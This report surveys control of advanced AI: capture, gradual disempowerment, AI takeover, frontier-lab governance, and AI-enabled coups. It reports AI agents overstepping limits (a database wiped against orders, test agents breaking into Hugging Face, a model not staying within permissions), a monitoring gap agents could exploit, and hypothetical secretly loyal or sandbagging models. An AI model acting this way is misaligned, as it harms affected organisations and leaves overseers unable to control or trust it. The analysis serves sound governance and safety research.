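# Who controls advanced AI: scenarios of captured and lost control, and how they compare with extinction

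## What it means to control advanced AI, and the ways control can fail

Control of advanced artificial intelligence is a subject within AI governance, the field that studies how companies, states and the public direct the building and use of AI. Many researchers think AI could cause a national or global catastrophe, but they disagree over who would be in charge when it happened. Some fear that a small group of people will use AI to rule everyone else. Some fear AI systems that pursue their own goals, and others describe people gradually ceasing to make important decisions, although nobody has removed them from power. A contrasting expectation is that many companies, governments and citizens will continue to share power over AI, much as they do over other technologies.

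This report is mostly about *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the few projects that build them. "General-purpose" means that one system can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering medical questions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment on which nominees of more than 30 countries and international bodies advised, ties the term "frontier AI" to whatever today's most advanced systems can do, so an unchanged system can drop out of the frontier as more capable ones appear.

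### Three things called control

Engineers mostly use "control" to mean steering a system, which includes setting its goals, correcting it when it goes wrong and switching it off. Bengio and colleagues likewise define control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired direction, including by halting it. Official texts differ over how bad a failure of steering must be before it counts as "loss of control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared two of them in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report sets a higher threshold, under which systems must operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In one real case, a coding system wiped a production database despite explicit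 orders to change nothing. This is arguably a loss of control under the European wording but not under the report's, since people had no trouble taking over again.

Chinese-language work has no settled definition either, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). The glossary distinguishes between a machine that stops working as people wish and people who can no longer manage it. The database case was only the first kind, because the machine did not work as people wished but its managers stayed in charge.

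Authority over the project is a separate matter. In the organisation behind each frontier system, someone decides what to train the system for, who may use it and whose instructions come first. Developers write such priorities into a *model specification*, a document that sets out how their AI should behave. This authority rests partly on law and partly on possession, above all of computer chips and the model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the files that contain them are the trained model. Authority can change hands without any fault in the system. Someone who copied the weights and had the chips to run them could steer the copy about as well as the developer steers the original.

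In its widest sense, control means a society's power over its own decisions. Bengio and colleagues call this collective autonomy, a group's effective capacity to form and act on shared beliefs, values and goals, free from undue outside influence and with real options. Elections and courts support it, as do less formal checks, such as an official's knowledge that subordinates may refuse an order or talk to a newspaper.

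Steering can work perfectly while this wider power fails. Suppose the head of a national tax authority replaces his auditors with AI systems and tells them to look for irregularities only among the government's critics. The systems do exactly as he asks and stop when he tells them to. If no court, parliament or journalist can find out about the order or reverse it, the public has lost its say over how the state treats it. The example follows one in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on the computer-science blog Windows on Theory, which argues that AI tax agents would not leak, blow the whistle or resign, as human agents might.

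Most published definitions of loss of control do not cover this case. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines it by what the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or undo. The paper also cites a bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025, which lists departures from human instructions and from the goals of a system's designers. But the tax chief is the operator, and the systems follow his instructions exactly. The definitions serve their purpose of helping people notice malfunctioning machines, but they cannot support the conclusion that a society whose machines work properly is in control of its own affairs.

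### Alignment, and to whom

*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the intended goals. The standard definitions deliberately leave open whose intentions count. In the glossary by Bengio and colleagues, they may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. The tax systems are well aligned with their chief but badly misaligned with the citizens they audit.

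So "solving alignment" could refer to two different achievements. A technique that made AI systems reliably do what their operators want would remove much of the danger from systems with goals of their own. It would not protect against a bad operator, and might help him by making his tools more reliable. A harder case is a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group while it appears to serve its official purpose. Such a system is aligned with that person or group, but its other users do not know this.

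### Four outcomes

One way to sort the scenarios is to ask who could change course if they decided to do so tomorrow.

*Capture* means that a person or small group has gained exclusive control of advanced AI, and through it power over others, without effective checks. The most extreme form is an *AI-enabled coup*, in which people illegitimately seize state power by relying on AI in place of human supporters. Capture can also happen lawfully, for instance if one company grows more powerful than any rival or regulator.

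It may also turn out that no person or institution can control advanced AI as a whole, even if each system does what its user asks. This could happen through *gradual disempowerment*, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human work and judgment. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar process, passive loss of control, in which wide adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too much for decisions and other important functions.

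In an *AI takeover*, AI systems hold decisive power and pursue their own goals rather than any human's. The safety report defines loss of control more broadly. For example, a system that escaped its operators and kept running on rented servers would be outside anyone's control, even if it didn't hold decisive power.

The remaining possibility is that control stays dispersed. Many actors could then influence the course of advanced AI, but none could determine it alone, because firms compete, states check one another and voters can remove governments. The result could still be unfair or unsafe.

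| Outcome | Can people steer the systems? | Who has authority over the projects? | Does society keep power over its decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Yes, for the captors | One person or a small group | No |
| Loss without seizure | Often, one system at a time | The same owners and officials as before, at least on paper | Less and less |
| AI takeover | No | No human in any effective sense | No |
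| Dispersed control | Mostly | Many companies and states | Yes, though unevenly |

The line between captured and lost control is not sharp. If everyone depends on one company's AI, the company can seem to outsiders to have captured control, while its directors feel that competition leaves them no real choice.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) divides the field differently. It sorts expert opinion into a dominance doctrine (whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power), an extinction doctrine (humanity loses control of it and dies out or is permanently powerless) and a replacement doctrine (AI takes over many human tasks without overturning the economic or geopolitical order). Proponents of the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop, but disagree about whether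 the operators of such a system could keep it under their control. The danger is capture if they could and AI takeover if they could not. The scheme is less useful for the other two outcomes, because it classes both a sudden hostile takeover and a gradual handover to AI as extinction, and its replacement doctrine includes people who worry a good deal about concentrated power.

The Windows on Theory essay describes five overlapping families of bad outcomes. In one, the "hot mess", many smaller troubles add up and no single cause stands out. Its author guesses that a bad transition would most likely end this way. In the scenario he sketches, job losses, a terrorist attack and secret national projects lead step by step to a first strike between great powers. The scenario suggests that dispersed control is not necessarily safe, since nobody captures control along the way and it stays dispersed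 almost to the end.

### Extreme concentration and lock-in

Capture comes in degrees, and some researchers have tried to define the most extreme cases. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, start from Max Weber's idea of power as the ability to get one's way even against resistance. Their definition has three parts. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe. The actor or group must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. The result must become so entrenched that others cannot "meaningfully" contest or reverse it.

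Several of these terms are loose. The definition does not specify how small a small group must be, or which population the majority belongs to. A dictator over 50 million people disempowers a whole country but less than one per cent of humanity. Stead and Hobbs refer elsewhere to global disempowerment, yet some of their examples, such as coups and a government's repression of its own citizens, are national. The definition also does not specify how much of the power must come from AI (most rulers would have armies and money as well) or whether it matters if the actor broke any law. The third part is perhaps the hardest to apply, because in its first years an order that nobody can reverse looks much like one that nobody has reversed yet. The definition may therefore be more useful for confirming a disaster than for warning of one.

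Other writers call that third part *lock-in*, where a situation such as one group's rule has become practically impossible to reverse. Stead and Hobbs explain it through what used to end bad regimes. Generals and ministers could turn on a ruler, workers and soldiers could withhold their labour, and rival states could apply pressure from outside. Eventually the ruler died or values changed. AI might weaken each of these checks, and even a ruler's death might not bring change if AI systems went on enforcing the ruler's values. Lock-in can also happen without a ruler. Stead and Hobbs list technological dependency, where a society cannot do without its AI systems because they have become essential or the alternatives have disappeared. This could trap people even if nobody intended it.

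### Where extinction fits

The four outcomes describe who holds power, and human extinction could result from several of them. The extinction literature mostly connects it with AI takeover, but a ruler who had captured advanced AI might also start a war that killed everyone, and a world of dispersed control might fail to stop a small group from releasing an engineered pathogen. Takeover might also leave people alive but without power. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree over whether loss of control could plausibly lead to extinction. Those who doubt it argue that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

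*Existential catastrophe* includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, even if people survive. A locked-in worldwide tyranny would therefore qualify.

Scales of harm can hide scenarios in which people survive but lose power. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in extinction, and the rest in events such as pandemics, war or the failure of critical infrastructure. The researchers place extinction at the extreme end of their scale, but concede that it may be over-represented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate. They leave out human disempowerment as too uncertain, so their scale cannot show how often writers imagine people surviving without power. A dictatorship with obedient machines would also be missing, because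 it would not count as a loss of control.

### Superintelligence and the speed of change

Much of the argument over control concerns systems that do not yet exist. *Superintelligence* is AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Some experts set the bar at surpassing the brightest individual minds, while others, as Amadori and colleagues note, set it at surpassing humanity's combined intelligence, which would give whoever controlled the system much more power.

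The route that most worries people is an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do the research that improves AI. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a sequence in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that AI that can stand in for human researchers will compress decades of development into years or months.

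Whether this will happen is uncertain. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They attribute many researchers' expectation of unprecedented change to this feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as from universities. This is good evidence that people inside the leading companies take the possibility seriously, but it is very little evidence of whether it will happen.

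Speed would strain all three kinds of control. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives examples of what AI capabilities could outrun: technical safety research, deliberation at the company, and society's ability to understand and respond. These correspond closely to steering, authority over the project, and collective decision. Speed could also widen gaps between rivals. On the dominance view that Amadori and colleagues describe, once AI does the research, even a small lead keeps growing until no competitor can catch up. Good's forecast depended on the machine being docile enough to tell "us" how to keep it under control. His "us" covered all of humanity, so he did not address which people would give the orders.

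### Who might hold or take control

Company heads direct frontier AI projects, and would need consent from fewer colleagues if AI did those colleagues' work. Heads of state control police and armies, and can command or pressure the companies on their territory. Military officials help decide which AI systems are used in weapons and command posts, and could turn those systems against their own government. Foreign governments may build rival systems, or use a lead in AI to dominate countries that are behind. Spies, criminals or insiders who steal model weights could run the system outside the safeguards its developer had put around it. Employees of AI companies can refuse orders, leak information or resign, and a few with deep access could tamper with a model in training to give it a secret loyalty. The public has influence through voting, working, buying and striking, but much of that influence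 depends on the other groups continuing to need the public.

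## Who controls the leading AI systems in 2026

In 2026 the managers of the company that builds a leading AI model usually decide whether to train, release, restrict or stop it. A board of directors can overrule or dismiss them, and at each of the biggest American developers one institution, or one or two people, can choose most of that board. Governments can punish a developer, refuse to buy from it and sometimes keep a model off their market, but they have much less power over what it trains in its own data centres.

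### Who appoints the boards

Five American companies build many of the best-known frontier systems: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok).

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still formally controls the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints all the directors of OpenAI Group, the business that builds and sells the models, and can replace them at any time. When the company adopted this structure in October 2025, the foundation held 26 per cent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27 per cent. The foundation's control comes from rights that no other shareholder has.

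The business is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider a stated mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware demanded more before they agreed not to oppose the restructuring. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics of the company's original plan, describes the terms the attorneys general obtained in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The directors must consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

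The critics call this a substantial improvement, but they doubt that the Foundation's power over directors is as strong as it looks. Nearly everyone on the Foundation's board also sits on the board of the business, so most of the people who could dismiss the directors are directors themselves. Other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Based on the stakes held in October 2025, and assuming one vote per share, they would have needed about nine in ten of the remaining shares to do this without the Foundation. The overlap between the boards therefore seems the more serious weakness.

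Appointments in 2026 only slightly changed the overlap between the boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company. In July the foundation added the heads of two large banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and the safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer, the same role OpenAI had given the committee's chair, Zico Kolter.

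An earlier OpenAI board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. C# Corner's *OpenAI announces new board lineup and governance structure* recounts that Microsoft briefly recruited him before OpenAI took him back and changed its board. Nearly all the staff had threatened to leave with him. The directors had the legal right to remove Altman but could not make the engineers work for anyone else. The staff's threat would have mattered less if AI systems had been doing most of the engineering.

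Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed beforehand, describes how two bodies divide power over the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders own a separate company that holds a single special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors.

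Public investors cannot outvote Anthropic's founders however much stock they buy, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can decide. Each also owns ordinary shares carrying about 1.6 per cent of the total vote. Together with the special share, these give the founders about 61 per cent when all seven agree.

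The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it can act only through the board, by choosing directors who would dismiss him. The company intends the trust to have five members, so in principle about three people, elected by neither the public nor the shareholders, could change the leadership of one of the most important AI companies. They have never tried, and OpenAI's experience suggests that the staff's reaction would matter as much as the trustees' rights.

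Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, traces the founders' share to older arrangements at other technology companies. Those companies have no equivalent of the trust. Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chair, and he holds most of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. The directors could dismiss him, but he could then replace them. Larry Page and Sergey Brin no longer manage Alphabet, Google's parent company, but together they hold slightly more than half its votes. They can therefore change the board that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answers to. xAI became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026. Musk runs SpaceX and controls most of its votes.

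| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who could dismiss the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board of the business, most of whose members also sit on the Foundation's board |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses a majority, and the founders' votes decide the rest | The board, if the directors whom the trust elects agree |
| Google | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Alphabet's board |
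| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board in theory, but he could replace it |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | The board in theory, but he could replace it |

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to give someone the power to say no to the chief executive on the public's behalf. Meta and xAI each depend much more on one man's judgment, so fewer people would have to agree to a bad decision, though this doesn't necessarily mean their models are more dangerous.

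### The Hugging Face incident

A company can have a clear chain of authority and still not know what its systems are doing. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were working as agents, AI systems that pursue long tasks by themselves using tools such as web browsers. Between 11 and 13 July, agents from the test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had turned off the models' usual safeguards because it expected the models to stay inside a closed test area, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

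METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation in late August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them. Nobody at OpenAI had ordered an attack on Hugging Face, and during that week nobody there was in a position to stop one.

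By the stricter definitions of loss of control, this probably does not qualify, since OpenAI could still act against the agents once it knew about them. Until then, however, its power to switch them off was of little use. The case was not unique. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during tests between May and August.

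### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

OpenAI slowed its work several times after the incident. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. For two weeks it stopped using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the models it was preparing to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

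On 20 September another model reached the internet during training, this time from an environment that OpenAI had redesigned to keep models offline. OpenAI paused frontier training again and had teams of its own agents look for further weaknesses. Training resumed on 1 October, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives the model as an example of what the company holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

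OpenAI took a middle course with the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, releasing it in September but limiting its strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The company therefore decides which outsiders may use a tool that could help them defend computer systems or break into them. Governments usually make such decisions themselves when the tool is a weapon.

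OpenAI has presented all of these as its own decisions. They are good evidence that a developer can stop when it wants to, but weaker evidence about who inside the company can make it stop. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations. The Foundation's safety committee oversees these decisions. The November post says only that the advisory group "may" review a decision and the committee may oversee it. OpenAI's statement about the September pause says "we" without specifying who made the decision.

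So it is unclear whether the committee ordered any of the pauses, approved them or heard about them later. A case where the committee blocked a release that managers wanted would be better evidence of its power, but OpenAI has not disclosed one. This could mean that the committee is weak, or that managers anticipate its objections and change their plans before it has to block a release.

Outside reviewers had some access but no veto. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have exploited to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times noted that OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. OpenAI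 had resumed training three weeks before the report.

OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would be a change from checking models mainly before release. However, unless someone outside the company reviews the documents, OpenAI would still be judging the safety of its own training runs.

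### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The clearest contest between a developer and a state in 2026 was over what the US military could do with Claude. Anthropic says it was the first company to deploy frontier models on the government's classified networks, in June 2024. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that it was one of four AI companies to sign defence contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025.

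The Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic asked for two exceptions: fully autonomous weapons, because it argued that today's models are not reliable enough for them, and mass surveillance of Americans, because it argued that this violates fundamental rights. The talks failed. On 27 February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a supply chain risk. The department formally did so on 3 March.

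This goes much further than cancelling a contract, because the government can use the label to stop its contractors and subcontractors from using the company's products. A business that sells parts to the military might therefore have to stop using Claude, even if it has no dispute with Anthropic. The government normally applies the label to firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, defended the label on television on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks, in which he complained that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that because the department's suppliers are largely weapons developers, a tool they cannot use for weapons is a risk to the supply chain. The restrictions he described are much broader than the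 two exceptions Anthropic says it requested, so the two sides seem to disagree even about what is in dispute.

The department had issued two designations under different laws, and the courts have split over them. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco struck down one of them as "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her order still let the Pentagon drop Claude and choose another supplier. As Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, a customer may reject a vendor's terms, but the government may not use its other powers to punish the vendor for refusing and for criticising it in public.

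On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding that the department had "ample support" (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The law firm Steptoe attributes the different results largely to differences between the two statutes (*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The appeals court did not dispute that the first law requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. It read the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, as requiring only a reasonable judgment that a product poses a risk, whatever its maker intends. The dissenting judge thought that both laws require malice.

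The majority cited evidence about who controls a deployed model. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had told the department that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court accepted that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send it updates.

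On this reasoning, a developer's lasting influence over its own model can count as a security risk. The concern has some merit, since a commander would not want a supplier to decide which operations go ahead. But the argument could apply to nearly every developer, because almost all of them train their own models and can update them. In a brief of 20 October, seventeen former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations warned that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also pointed out that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before he issued the formal finding, and took this as a sign that the reasons came afterwards.

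Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the court had not decided. The second designation stands until the court agrees to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected it to agree because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

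So far neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has been able to force the other to accept its terms for using Claude. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. It also continued to depend on Anthropic for a time, using its models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker, citing the broadcaster CNBC. One developer's refusal evidently matters most when the state has no good substitute. If several companies offer similar models, the most accommodating one largely determines what the military can do.

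### What governments can compel, and what they can request

The US federal government has no general power to approve or stop the training of a frontier model, but it has other powers that it can use selectively. According to Harris and Cho, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June. Even a short restriction can be costly for a company with customers around the world, and this one came while Anthropic was fighting the same administration in court.

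For frontier AI in general, the administration has relied on promises. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court could enforce it. The companies still have some reason to comply, because they saw what happened to Anthropic when it fell out with the government. But if they comply out of fear of displeasing the administration, what they have promised can change whenever the administration wants something different.

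On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to send Trump recommendations. One question in its charter is whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Michael, who had defended the measures against Anthropic, is one of its three vice chairs, and Hegseth is a member.

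Clayton has insisted that developers are responsible when their agents break into websites. After the visa applications came to light, he told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. For now, this instruction rests more on his influence as an official than on a defined legal power. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the task force for lacking a durable strategy with authority from Congress.

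Some of the strongest powers over AI companies in the United States belong to individual states. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can go to court if OpenAI breaks its agreements with them, or if the OpenAI Foundation's directors neglect their duty to its mission. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet with the attorneys general's offices at least quarterly, and the company must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that would narrow the Foundation's rights. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the safety committee failed to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons. These powers exist because OpenAI began as a charity, and they do not extend to Meta or xAI.

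California also regulates frontier developers in general through the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large ones to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit this law and the European code of practice. Illinois has since passed an audit law. Such disclosure helps outsiders notice a problem but does not give them a way to stop a training run.

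The European Union can go further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers mainly cover models that companies place on the European market. A developer could respond by keeping a model out of Europe and selling it elsewhere, and the Commission has little power over a model that an American company uses only internally.

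China's government has closer control over its developers. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, so officials can prevent a release as well as punish one. They also have informal influence through state investment, licences and Communist Party committees within companies, and a Chinese developer would find it much harder than Anthropic did to challenge the defence ministry in court. The 2023 rules do not cover research and development that a company keeps from the public. Like the European rules, they are strongest at the point of release, but harm can occur earlier, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

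## The view that a small group will use AI to take power

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the company's staff got him back by threatening to leave. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that all leaders depend on people who could refuse to work for them, and that advanced AI may end this dependence. A few people, or even one person, could then take over a state, including an established democracy.

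The authors worry most about the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Their argument is mostly about opportunity, and they make no claim about how many of these people would want to seize power. In the cases they find most plausible, the person starts out wanting much less than that. He might act for his own glory, for an ideology, or because he believes holding back would lead to a catastrophe.

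It also assumes AI much more capable than anything that existed when they wrote, in April 2025. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack, and can run robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. Several heads of AI companies expected AI of roughly this kind within about ten years. Median forecasts in a 2023 survey of AI researchers were later, ranging from 2047 to 2116 depending on how the question defined the milestone.

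### The people a ruler needs

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both. All of them can refuse. Davidson and colleagues cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. A third official carried out the order, but the episode badly damaged Nixon. A leader who expects a refusal may also never give the order.

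Someone who has taken power still needs other people's cooperation to keep it. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. The soldiers had the guns, but the country could not function without everyone else. If AI could do strikers' work, a strike would no longer put much pressure on the government. A new ruler could eventually use AI to replace even the allies who had helped him take power, who are the people best placed to remove him.

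AI could also strengthen this check, since a robot that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. So the argument depends on whom the systems obey, who knows about it, and who has access to the most capable ones.

### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Leaders have to earn and keep people's loyalty, but AI systems could be trained to be loyal. Davidson and colleagues call an AI workforce *singularly loyal* if it obeys one person or a small group. In the simplest case, the leader openly demands this loyalty. They expect public pressure for AI in government and the armed forces to follow the law as well as instructions, but they doubt that the pressure will always be enough. Leaders would find obedient systems useful long before they thought of seizing power, and in a war or a pandemic few people would look closely at what a government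 was deploying.

It is also hard to specify what an obedient but law-abiding system should do. Suppose an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without saying which comes first. In a constitutional crisis, the authorities may disagree about what the law is, and the robots may know only what their commanders have told them. A leader with good AI advice could search for the legal argument most likely to persuade them, even if it relied on a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

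The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has already raised a mild version of this problem, though nobody involved was planning a coup. The Pentagon feared that Claude might refuse to help during an operation. But if a military insists on AI that never refuses a commander, it also removes a safeguard against illegitimate orders, unless someone has trained the AI to recognize them.

A secret loyalty would avoid the public argument. Davidson and colleagues think the person most likely to create one is an executive at a leading AI company, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also try. In 2025 they judged that the deceptive behaviour researchers could train into models was still basic and easy to detect (a later section covers the evidence). Putting a sophisticated loyalty into a prominent model would also have taken a lot of technical work, which coworkers would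 probably have noticed.

Automation could remove those colleagues. If AI systems did the company's research, an executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on. Eventually a descendant might run government offices or weapons, and the officials who tested it would be looking for a flaw introduced several generations earlier. The authors accept that detection methods will also improve, but they fear that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access to the model and its training data.

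The third risk factor is *exclusive access*, which means that a few people can use AI much stronger than anyone else's. One way this could happen is that the number of leading projects shrinks, because training costs keep rising, a government merges the projects, or the first company to automate AI research leaves the others behind. Davidson estimated a 40 per cent chance that, in the four months after that research is fully automated, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. If so, a rival four months behind would be about three years behind at the earlier pace of progress.

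Access could also narrow to fewer people inside a project. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and they have reason to keep the most dangerous capabilities from the public and from most of their own staff. A chief executive could demand an exception for himself, citing productivity, and a president could do the same, citing national security. Human researchers now need access to the strongest models, but they would no longer need it once AI did the research.

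The evidence on concentration was mixed in 2025 and still is. By one estimate, the cost of training a frontier model was growing about 2.5 times a year, which favours the richest companies. But the computation needed to reach a given level of ability was falling by a factor of three each year, so smaller developers could often match frontier models a year or two later. More than twenty groups had trained very expensive models since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. In 2026 OpenAI reserved GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers, which is consistent with the argument. However, OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, so the expected fall in the number of leading projects had not obviously begun.

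Each risk factor makes the others worse. Openly loyal AI systems in a company's laboratory could hide loyalties in the models it sells. Someone with exclusive access to a highly capable AI could ask it how to get obedient AI into the army, or whether the army's existing systems would obey him in a crisis. Secret loyalty can also create exclusive access, if a model fully helps the person it secretly serves while deliberately doing worse work for everyone else or giving them misleading advice.

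### Project Prometheus

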